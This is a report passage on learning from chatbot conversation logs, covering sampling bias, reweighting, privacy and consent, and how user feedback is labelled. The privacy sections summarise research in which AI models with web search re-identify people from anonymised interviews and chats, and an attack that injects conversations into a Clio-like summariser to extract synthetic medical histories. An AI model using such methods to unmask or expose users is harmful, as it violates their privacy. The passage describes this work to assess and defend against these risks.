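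Models also influence what users say next. In InVivoGPT, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, most noticeably after OpenAI released GPT-4o. If an assistant ends its answer by offering to make a table and the user says "yes please", the model has largely determined that reply. Such messages are far less common in logs from 2023.

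For these reasons, an old log reflects an old model even if the researcher uses only the users' messages. What people ask for may also change as new users join. Over six months, simple look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot conversations, although individual users changed little. Hicke and Tomlinson traced most of this change to new users, who behaved differently from the start. A log from an assistant's first year therefore mostly records the preferences of early adopters.

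### Users who complain

Only some users in a log react to the answers they get. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labelled 17% as negative feedback, 1% as positive and 82% as neither. Jin and colleagues, who found a similarly tiny share of praise, point out that satisfied users often just leave, though some dissatisfied ones do too. The imbalance therefore doesn't mean that people were unhappy 17 times as often as they were happy.

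People who complain may differ from those who don't. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 bad answers to programmers and 1,000 to cooks. The programmers, who are used to reporting errors, complain about 300 of them. The cooks complain about 50 and look up the other recipes elsewhere. Judging by complaints in the log, the assistant seems six times worse at programming than at cooking, so a developer who counts them would focus on programming even though the cooks got just as many bad answers.

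Researchers often narrow the selection further. Jin and colleagues kept English-speaking WildChat users with between 3 and 100 conversations, then used a language model to pick out those who gave meaningful feedback. This was reasonable for their aim of summarising each user's preferences in a persona, since it is hard to infer much about those from a single message. But their model therefore learned from people who came back repeatedly and gave feedback. In a separate sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues inferred that 84.5% wanted serious, formal answers and only 4.9% wanted casual ones. Given who uses WildChat, developers should be cautious about assuming that the public shares these preferences.

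### Many users or many conversations

Two experiments tested whether learning from more people helps when the amount of data stays the same. Jin and colleagues trained a model on improved answers based on the corrections of 1,268 users, each of whom contributed only a few interactions. For comparison, they built datasets of equal size from 10 users with many conversations each. They had a language model judge the answers from the point of view of other WildChat users. The model trained on 1,268 users won more often, and its lead grew with the amount of data.

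Peng and colleagues ran a less extreme version with a reward model trained to predict how satisfied WildChat users were with an answer. At each of several dataset sizes, they compared two training sets, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every size, the set with more users gave the better reward model on RM-Bench, an existing test in which a reward model chooses the better of two answers. The benefit therefore isn't limited to predicting the tastes of other WildChat users.

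Together, the experiments are good evidence for limiting how much any one person contributes to the training data, but they don't show why it helps. Ten people ask about fewer subjects than a thousand do, so the gain could come from more varied requests or from more varied opinions. To separate the two, an experiment would have to keep the requests the same and vary only who reacts to them. Both experiments also drew all their users from WildChat, one in English only and the other in English and Chinese, so even a sample of a thousand users includes only the kinds of people who use WildChat.

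### Reweighting, and what it can't repair

If a log contains too many people of one kind, the standard remedy is to give their conversations less weight. A group's weight is its share of the population the developer cares about divided by its share of the log. Suppose coders make up 10% of that population but 40% of the log. Each coder's conversation gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, and everyone else's gets 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. In a log of 1,000 conversations, the 400 from coders then count as 100, and the other 600 count as 900.

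Weighting can change a result noticeably. If 80% of the coders' conversations go well and 60% of the others do, weighting lowers the overall success rate from 68% to 62%. In training, a developer can multiply each example's effect on the model by its weight, or pick examples with a probability proportional to that weight.

The correction costs some precision, because it relies more heavily on fewer conversations. A common estimate of how many equally weighted conversations would be just as informative is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

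1,000² / (400 × 0.25² + 600 × 1.5²) ≈ 727

In this example, the developer loses about a quarter of the data's value. The loss grows when a group is rare in the log. Travel accounts for 0.6% of light users' conversations in WildChat and 3.2% in Copilot, so matching Copilot would mean counting each travel conversation more than five times. In InVivoGPT, four people are 65 or older. If that age group made up 15% of the target population, each of the four would have a weight of about 11, and their personal habits would represent everyone in it. Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the log.

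Reweighting also requires knowing the right share for each kind of user or request. WildChat has no information about users' age, income or occupation, and the best figures on what people ask assistants come from companies describing their own customers. The data also can't determine whether the target should be all users, all conversations or people who don't use an assistant yet, so the developer must decide.

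Even with the right shares, weighting works only if the coders in the log are like coders elsewhere. Suh and Chang tested a similar assumption. They selected parts of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with the same mix of tasks, topics, kinds of follow-up and message lengths, then trained a new classifier to tell them apart. Matching the collections this way lowered accuracy only from 78.7% to 74.9%, where guessing would give 50%. People in the two collections evidently write differently even when they ask for the same sorts of things.

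Matching conversations by the classifier's scores worked better for Suh and Chang, and it also removed much of the difference in topics and tasks. A developer could use such scores as finer weights, but would need a sample of messages from the target population to train the classifier. Companies have such samples for their own products, but outside researchers usually don't.

Weighting can't recover reactions that nobody wrote down. In the invented example of the programmers and the cooks, multiplying the cooks' 50 complaints by 20 would give the right total of 1,000 bad answers, but a developer would need to know how many cooks had kept quiet to choose that number. Multiplying would also assume that the quiet cooks disliked the same things as the ones who complained.

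## Private information in conversation logs, and users' consent

Private information in a conversation is mixed into the text, so a company can't remove it before publication by deleting the columns for names and addresses, as it could with answers to a form. In the email example, the user never gives a name, but any teammate who read the log would know who was moving Thursday's project review.

### Why conversations are hard to anonymise

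A search for "knee pain" reveals little about the person typing it. Ko, Jeong and colleagues note in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) that an assistant may ask how the injury happened, and the user may answer with the place, the date and the sport. Few people fit all of these details, even though each one fits many. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 2,000 work at the university, 40 of those study rivers, and only one of the 40 hurt a knee skiing in March.

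Ko and colleagues tested whether a model could narrow down a user's identity this way from real ChatGPT logs. They chose 30 conversations with private content, replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders, and gave the whole set to a Gemini model that could search the web. The model combined an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and some dates with public career histories, and named one person. The researchers could confirm the match because the logs came from their own group of at most twelve people. Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad group. This kind of identification is therefore possible, but the experiment is too small to show how often it would succeed.

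Users also reveal things about other people. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found private emails and text messages that WildChat users had pasted in word for word, many of them about work or money. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8% of the exchanges in InVivoGPT's donated ChatGPT histories. Those relatives and friends didn't agree to have their information shared.

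### How much personal information logs contain

Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial detector of personal data on a sample of 5,000 WildChat conversations, one per IP address. It flagged more than 70% of users' queries, even though WildChat's creators had already used automatic tools to remove personal data. Most of the hits were names of people and organisations, including characters in stories, so the figure overstates the problem. Email and street addresses were rare, but nearly all were genuine, and one user had pasted in a real passport number. Almost 15% of queries also touched on sensitive topics that such detectors don't cover, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

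Later studies used complete ChatGPT histories. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected 1.24 million messages from donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of them. Karnam and colleagues reported it in 22% of exchanges and 35% of conversations from InVivoGPT's American and European donors. The gap between the two studies means little, because they define personal information differently and the model that labelled InVivoGPT matched human labels for personal data only 79% of the time.

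Users seem to disclose more personal information over time. In InVivoGPT, between 60% and 70% of participants revealed something personal in the early months, and over 90% did so after the release of GPT-4o. They also revealed more kinds of information. Users who agree at the start to share their conversations therefore can't know how personal the later ones will be.

### De-identification

Most collections start with de-identification, in which a program scans the text for names, phone numbers and similar details and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. WildChat's creators used a rule-based tool, and Mireshghallah and colleagues found that it often missed details in an unusual format. The creators removed more sensitive data after researchers reported it, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Detectors have improved since then, but *Broad and Efficient PII Detection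 with Unified Labels* (2026) warns that the new detector it presents can still miss identifiers and should not be relied on alone.

Even if a detector removed every name and other identifying detail from a conversation, the story a person tells can still identify them. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to particular published works. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) then searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

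Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, so Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They generated 822 synthetic interviews from the public web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models identified 47–48% of these people. When the researchers masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had identified, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. These people were easy to identify because they all had public web pages, so 3.4% is probably a better guide to the minimum risk for an ordinary professional. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' accuracy, but it would also make a log less useful for research.

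An attacker might only want to know a user's demographic traits, such as age or gender. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which donors stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a model to guess users' traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Country was easier to guess because Brazilians often write in Portuguese and some place names may have remained. The model misclassified half of the women as men and didn't place any user aged 45 or over in the right age group. An advertiser or insurer using such guesses would therefore misjudge some users, in addition to exposing private information about others.

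Someone may also be able to link de-identified conversations to each other by their similarity. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied services that forward people's messages to an AI company without revealing who sent them. They matched each anonymous conversation to the most similar one from a known user, with a threshold set so that the method wrongly matched at most 10% of users who weren't in the company's records. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in SWE-Chat, a log of programmers working with coding agents, and for up to 10% of WildChat users. Rewriting the messages in a uniform style did little to prevent this.

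The SWE-Chat result comes from about 30 people, who may have kept returning to the same projects. The WildChat result depends heavily on the threshold. With 1,000 known users and 1,000 strangers, the method would correctly identify up to 100 people and could match 100 strangers to the wrong person. Matching works better with more text to compare. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) matched up to 68% of pseudonymous online profiles, with 90% of the matches correct.

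### Publishing only summaries

A company can also keep the conversations to itself and publish only what large groups of them have in common. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, does this in four steps:

1. A small language model describes what the user wanted in each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. A program groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
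3. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more is acceptable.

Each step catches some of what the previous one missed, but all of them depend on language models or on the size of a group, and an outsider can manipulate both. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed this on a local copy of Clio. The attacker added misleading conversations to the data and then read the published summaries. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic medical chats, with almost no wrong answers. The model that grades summaries missed major leaks. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations, and nobody has shown it working on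 Anthropic's live system.

In August 2026 Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude's usage through this system. Outside auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker who can both add conversations and see the results, a more plausible threat now that outsiders take part. Their objection is reasonable, though adding enough conversations to a service as large as Claude would be difficult.

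Summaries also contain no prompts, answers or follow-up messages for a developer to train on, though they can show, for example, that many users complain about overlong emails.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces hope about what a model will leave out with a mathematical limit. A program satisfies it if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result only slightly. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. For a program *M*, any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*,

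Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceeding that limit. Suppose a summary has a 20% chance of mentioning a rare illness when a certain conversation is left out. Including the conversation can raise that chance to at most about 22% if ε = 0.1, or about 54% if ε = 1. To meet such a limit, a program caps how much each record can contribute and adds random noise.

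Urania applies differential privacy to chat logs. It groups the conversations with a noisy clustering method, adds noise to the group sizes, and drops groups whose noisy size is small. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations.

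Liu and colleagues tried four settings on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the topics found by a Clio-like system also appeared in Urania's summaries. The privacy costs of the steps add up, which gives the totals in this table:

| Setting | Total ε | Largest possible change in a probability (e^ε) | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 24 million times | 0.723 |
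| "Low privacy" | 14 | 1.2 million times | 0.461 |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 3,000 times | 0.271 |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 148 times | 0.078 |

These are worst-case limits, and real leaks would probably be far smaller. But even the strictest setting allows a 0.5% chance to rise to 74%, and the summaries lose most of the topics at that setting. The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so ε is ten times as large for someone with ten conversations in the log. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users to future work, which is a serious gap because heavy users have many conversations.

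Developers can also use differential privacy to make synthetic training data. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) learns people's preferences under a privacy limit, then generates new preference pairs that reflect them. Models trained on these pairs did better than models trained with noise on the real pairs, for every ε from 0.5 to 8. They also did better than models trained on the real pairs without privacy protection. The synthetic data can't contain more information about people's preferences than the original, so better-written answers probably explain this. *DP-RFT* (2026) applies a related idea to whole texts, including WildChat conversations, without showing individual private examples to the model that writes the synthetic ones.

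### Deleting logs, or leaving them on the device

A company can't leak or hand over conversations it no longer has, so a short retention period is a simple and effective protection. It doesn't protect copies that others have made, and a court can order the company to suspend deletion.

Another option is to train on the user's own phone or computer. Each device adjusts a copy of the model using local conversations and sends back only the changes to its parameters, which the company averages over many users. Google has used this method, called federated learning, to improve word suggestions in its Gboard keyboard. The changes can reveal some of the text behind them, so developers add noise or use encryption that lets the server see only the total. The bigger practical obstacle for a large assistant is that the model doesn't fit on a phone, so it runs in a data centre and the conversations go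 there anyway.

### What a trained model remembers

Deleting a conversation from the log doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and the best way to predict an unusual string, such as a phone number, is to memorise it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. Larger models memorise more, and a model is more likely to memorise repeated text, such as the phone number in an email signature that a user pastes into fifty conversations. Removing duplicates before training therefore reduces the risk.

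Removing a conversation's effect from a trained model is much harder than removing the conversation from the data before training. Training spreads the effect over billions of parameters and mixes it with the effects of other conversations, so it can't be erased from one place. The only certain method is to retrain the model without the conversation, which is too expensive to repeat for every request. Cheaper methods train the model not to produce the unwanted text, but testers can show only that the prompts they have tried don't produce it. An opt-out is therefore most useful before training starts.

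### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI and Anthropic treat consumers differently from businesses. On ChatGPT's free and individual paid plans, OpenAI uses conversations for training unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. Anthropic didn't train on consumers' chats by default until it changed its terms in August 2025. It then asked users to choose, but it showed existing users a switch already set to "on". If a user allows training, Anthropic can keep their chats for up to five years. Otherwise, it removes deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI also removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has a legal duty to keep them or has already de-identified them.

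Even if a ChatGPT user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The user could easily think they were sharing only their opinion of that one answer.

Neither company trains on conversations from its business plans or programming interface by default. OpenAI also offers some business customers "zero data retention", meaning it doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after replying.

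Consumers may not realise that people can read what they write. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked internal documents that contractors were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal details. *Project Lily* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the report. Hundreds of contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, partly to make the model less flattering and less likely to present itself as human. They sometimes see whole conversations, but not usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal data first and admits that some gets through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers.

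Cornelißen points out that human review is a normal part of training and that nobody broke into any system. But a user can permit training and still be surprised that people read the conversations, because "improving the model" sounds like something a computer does alone.

### European law

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. It can ask for consent or argue that it has a legitimate interest that people's own interests don't override. The rules are stricter for data about health, religion or sexual orientation, all of which often come up in ordinary conversations. People can object to the use of their data and ask a company to erase it.

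The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, but data are still personal if someone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. AI models with web search make it easier to identify people, so a log that was anonymous in 2023 may not be anonymous now. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

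Companies must also tell people how they use their data. Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that this duty falls on the company that collects the data, as Constantin notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI, which has a separate *Europe privacy policy* (2026), is therefore responsible for telling ChatGPT's users about human reviewers.

### Lawsuits, bankruptcy and disputed discoveries

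The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. This requirement ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), although the newspaper still wanted OpenAI to keep some data from April to September.

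The Times also demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence. OpenAI objected publicly in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand them over in de-identified form, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Sharing the conversations with lawyers bound by confidentiality rules is much less risky than releasing them publicly. But the users had no say, and no privacy setting would have shown them that their chats might become evidence in someone else's lawsuit.

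Bankruptcy can also transfer users' conversations to another company. The companion service Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). State attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The sale would therefore give people's conversations with a companion chatbot to a company they had not chosen to confide in.

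Some researchers suspect that AI companies benefited from their unpublished ideas. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and its biology team could not access them. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up a method for the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work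 and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

### Opt-out or opt-in

An opt-out policy lets a company use conversations until the user objects, while an opt-in policy requires it to get the user's agreement first. Most people leave settings alone, so opt-out gives developers much more data, but a user's failure to object is poor evidence that they agreed. Opt-in gives better evidence of agreement but a smaller, less typical sample.

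Opt-out and opt-in consent both change whose conversations are in the log. Suppose that 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users mainly discuss their health. With an opt-out, half of them object, compared with a tenth of the other users. The log then has 860 users, and the share who mainly discuss their health falls from 10% to 5.8%. With an opt-in, 5% of the health users and 20% of the others agree. The log then has 185 users, and five of them, or 2.7%, mainly discuss their health. A developer could give those five more weight, but they are unlikely to have the same worries as the 95 who did not agree.

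The exemption for businesses has a similar effect. A consumer log has few conversations from company accounts, and most of its workplace requests come from people using personal accounts.

An opt-out is defensible for training inside a company if the company explains it clearly and asks again when the uses change. Companies should ask for explicit agreement before they publish conversations, which nobody can undo, or let strangers read whole conversations. WildChat asked users to agree before publication, and one still pasted in a passport number, so de-identification is necessary even with agreement. Letting users choose for each conversation would also help. ChatGPT and Claude both offer temporary or incognito chats that the companies don't use for training, so a user can keep one medical question private without withdrawing everything else. However, the log then contains fewer medical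 questions, so developers have less evidence of how well the model answers them.

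## Finding and labelling users' reactions

To learn from a log that has been collected and de-identified, a developer has to find the follow-up messages in which users react to an answer, then classify each reaction. People can't read millions of conversations, so researchers define categories, explain them to a language model with a few examples, and have the model label the messages. People then label a small sample to check the model's labels.

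Peng and colleagues filtered WildChat-4.8M to English and Chinese conversations with histories of at most 20 turns. They removed requests that needed images, web searches or an attached document, and queries of fewer than five words. They then used the open model gpt-oss-120b to label each remaining exchange, based on the request, the answer and the follow-up. If the five-word minimum also applied to follow-ups, it removed every reply that said only "thanks" or "that's wrong", which could affect the result.

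### Three labelling schemes

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend proposed five types of feedback in 2024, one positive and four negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) adopted them in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*:

- **Positive feedback:** the user praises the answer.
- **Rephrasing:** the user words the request differently to get a better answer.
- **Make aware without correction:** the user says that the answer is wrong, but not how to fix it.
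- **Make aware with correction:** the user also says how to fix it.
- **Ask for clarification:** the user asks for information that the answer left out.

Any other follow-up counts as no feedback. If a message fits several negative types, Liu and colleagues prefer the more informative label, such as correction over rephrasing.

Researchers don't always use these names in the same way. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) define "ask for clarification" for their labelling model as doubting the answer, as in "Are you sure?" This definition doesn't cover a request for missing details, which Liu and colleagues' description does.

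Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a more detailed scheme in *WildFeedback*. They adapted it from SPUR, a method in which GPT-4 read conversations that came with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and worked out what satisfied and dissatisfied users tend to write. The scheme has nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, and a message can have several. The percentages show how often human annotators chose each sign in a sample of 50 conversations:

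| Satisfaction | Share | Dissatisfaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise: "excellent", "amazing" | 30.4% | Revision: asks for changes or repeats the question | 50.4% |
| Gratitude: thanks the model | 19.8% | Factual error: points out a mistake | 18.6% |
| Getting there: says the answer is better but not yet right | 18.4% | Negative feedback: expresses annoyance or anger | 9.6% |
| Acknowledgment: understands or agrees | 15.6% | Style: wants another tone, length or format | 7.0% |
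| Compliance: follows the model's suggestion | 4.6% | Insufficient detail: wants something more specific | 5.5% |
| Humor: jokes with the model | 3.5% | Unrealistic expectation: won't accept the model's limits | 4.8% |
| Positive closure: ends on a good note | 2.8% | Ignored: says the answer missed the request | 3.9% |
| Learning: shows interest in something new | 2.8% | No engagement: doesn't respond to the model's question | 0.2% |
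| Personal details: shares more about themselves | 2.1% | Lower quality: finds the service worse than before | 0.0% |

Some of these signs depend on the assistant's habits as well as the user's opinion. Karnam and colleagues found a rise in followed suggestions. This scheme would count that rise as growing satisfaction, even if it happened only because assistants began ending more answers with an offer.

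Peng and colleagues instead grade each follow-up on a scale of five levels:

1. Explicit rejection: "This is wrong."
2. Error correction: "I asked for Python, not C++."
3. Neutral or unclear: "Okay, next question."
4. Positive engagement: "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?"
5. Explicit satisfaction: "Perfect answer."

Peng and colleagues describe the neutral level as the default when the evidence is weak, but they also let the labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, judge unclear cases by the quality of the answer. It can raise the label to level 4 if the answer is good and lower it to level 1 if the answer is poor, so these labels record the model's judgement rather than the user's. They also correct the labels of users who complained about a justified refusal.

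The email conversation from the start of this report would get these labels:

| Follow-up | Five types | WildFeedback | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "more formal, and leave out the budget" | make aware with correction | revision, style | 2, error correction |
| "thanks, that's perfect" | positive feedback | gratitude, praise | 5, explicit satisfaction |
| the question about 15% of 240 | no feedback | none | 3, neutral |

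The thanks and the sum are easy to label, but the correction is harder. It could also count as a rephrasing, though the priority rule decides between the two. On the five-level scale, "error correction" is meant for answers that broke an instruction, and this user hadn't mentioned tone or the budget before. A strict labeller might therefore choose "neutral", even though the correction is the most useful message in the conversation.

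The schemes suit different purposes. The five types help a developer find messages that contain a correction, which the developer can then use to rewrite the answer. The WildFeedback signs help show what people complain about, and the five levels provide a grade that a reward model can learn to predict.

### Why published rates differ

Four groups of researchers have measured how often WildChat users give feedback, and their figures are hard to compare because they count different things. This table converts them to a share of follow-ups:

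| Source | Published figure | What counts as feedback | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 12.8% of multi-turn conversations | any of the 18 signs | about 7.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | 17% negative and 1% positive | clear criticism or approval | 18% |
| Jin and colleagues | 26.5% of user messages are re-attempts with feedback, 1.3% praise | another try at the same task with something added, or praise | 38% |
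| Liu and colleagues | 165 of 179 follow-ups | any of the five types | 92% |

Part of the difference comes from what each paper counts. Jin and colleagues count messages, including opening requests, which make up 27% of the total and can't be reactions. Leaving them out raises the share. Shi and colleagues count whole conversations, and one complaint is enough to mark a long conversation. Their 12.8% also adds the 5,447 conversations with a sign of satisfaction to the 13,582 with a sign of dissatisfaction, so it counts any conversation with both signs twice. Shi and colleagues marked only 5.7% of individual messages, or about 7.5% after leaving out opening requests.

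Once the units match, most of the remaining difference comes from definitions. Jin and colleagues count a message as feedback if it refines the request in any way. In one of their examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, gets an answer, and then asks how the world's social classes see it. They label the second question a re-attempt with feedback, reasoning that it reveals what an ideal first answer would have covered. Under Peng and colleagues' rules, it would be a neutral follow-up question. Jin and colleagues' labelling prompt also includes the two user requests but not the answer between them, so the labelling model can't check whether anything was wrong with that answer.

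The 92% comes from only 34 conversations, and nearly half of the follow-ups in them are from the fifth turn or later, when feedback is much more common. Jin and colleagues report that re-attempts with feedback make up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn. Feedback can become more common even if answers don't get worse, because people who got what they wanted have often left by then. Those who remain are mostly still working on the same task, so almost anything they write refines an earlier request.

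The studies agree much more closely on praise. Peng and colleagues found it in 1% of the follow-ups they sampled, and Jin and colleagues and Shi and colleagues each found it in about 1.7%. "Thank you" is easy to recognise under any labelling scheme, but a request for a change may or may not be a complaint.

Even praise appears more common when researchers define it more broadly. In Peng and colleagues' first analysis, only about one in 18 feedback messages was positive. They then added the "positive engagement" level and relabelled 12,310 neutral messages as positive because the user had reacted well to a similar exchange within two turns. In the finished dataset, roughly three in ten feedback messages are positive. Because this increase came from changes in labelling, such figures should not be read as a satisfaction rate.

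### How accurate the labels are

Researchers usually report agreement between labellers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of messages that two labellers label the same way, and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two people each mark 20% of follow-ups as complaints. If they labelled at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of messages. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

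Two of the three researchers in the 2025 study independently labelled the same set of about 54 conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or none, and 0.60 when they also had to choose among the four negative types. So people mostly agree on whether a user is unhappy, but less often on the kind of complaint.

Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with expert annotators on 50 conversations. For satisfaction, agreement (kappa) was 0.69 between GPT-4 and the annotators and 0.70 between annotators. For dissatisfaction, the figures were 0.50 and 0.54. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, but they didn't agree very well on who was dissatisfied. A better model can't do much about that, because it would still be trained or tested on labels that people dispute.

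GPT-4 also missed many complaints, finding only 48% of the messages that annotators agreed expressed dissatisfaction, although 83% of its flags were correct. That seems good enough for training, because logs are large and a developer can do without half the complaints. But GPT-4 probably misses polite requests to try again more often than an angry "this is wrong", so the training data will contain too many blunt complaints. Missing half of them is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to count complaints, because the count could be far too low.

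It could also be too high. The accuracy figures imply that about 30% of the test messages expressed dissatisfaction, but GPT-4 flagged only 4.4% of messages in the full log. The test conversations evidently contained far more complaints than usual, which makes a detector look more reliable. In 1,000 messages with 300 complaints, GPT-4 would find 145 and wrongly flag about 29 other messages. With only 50 complaints, the same error rates would give 24 correct flags and 39 false ones. Developers should check a detector on an ordinary sample of the log they plan to use.

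Labelling whole conversations is harder still. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in two ways. When given short excerpts with one answer and the messages around it, the model made yes-or-no judgements about feedback with 81% accuracy. When it had to label every follow-up in a complete conversation, its accuracy fell to 42%, and it found only 36% of the feedback. About two thirds of the messages in this second test contained feedback, so always answering "yes" would have done better.

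The exact figures for the harder test are doubtful. Liu and colleagues report 49% accuracy for choosing among all six labels, but only 42% for the yes-or-no question. Both scores can't come from the same messages and labels, because choosing the right label also answers the yes-or-no question correctly. Newer models probably do better, but the result is a good reason to test a detector on complete conversations, which are what it will have to label.

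Even a correctly labelled complaint doesn't prove that the answer was bad. Liu and colleagues checked whether refusals or poor requests could explain complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in both logs and were no more common before complaints. They also scored requests on seven qualities, such as specificity. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, requests that led to complaints averaged 0.231, compared with 0.311 for random ones, so poor requests may explain some of the complaints there. In WildChat the averages were almost the same, at 0.317 and 0.314. Praise needs checking too, because users sometimes praise harmful answers.

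### General and personal feedback

Some complaints point to problems that anyone asking the same question would want fixed, while others apply only to the person who made them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. This is a clear correction, and the user should get a vegan recipe. But a model that learned from it to make every pasta recipe vegan would annoy most people.

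To separate general feedback from personal feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted negative feedback from English conversations in ShareLM. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for another user with the same question. Feedback about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing crucial information counts as general, while feedback about taste, such as "Make it shorter", or the user's own situation counts as personal. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as general. A human annotator reviewed 165 of its decisions and found 86.1% correct and 7.3% wrong, but didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

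This filter is sensible for facts but too strict for style. It would count both requests in "more formal, and leave out the budget" as personal, which is right for the budget but less clear for formality. If thousands of people ask for more formal work emails, the model's default is probably too casual and everyone would benefit from a change, but a labeller that sees one conversation at a time can't detect that pattern.

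Comparing many users would reveal shared preferences. When Shi and colleagues built a test set from WildChat, they had GPT-4 summarise what each dissatisfied user wanted, then sorted the requests and summaries into 70 groups. From each group they took the ten examples with the most typical preferences, so that the test would reflect common wishes instead of individual quirks. A developer could use the same method on training data, although it would favour the majority of people in the log.

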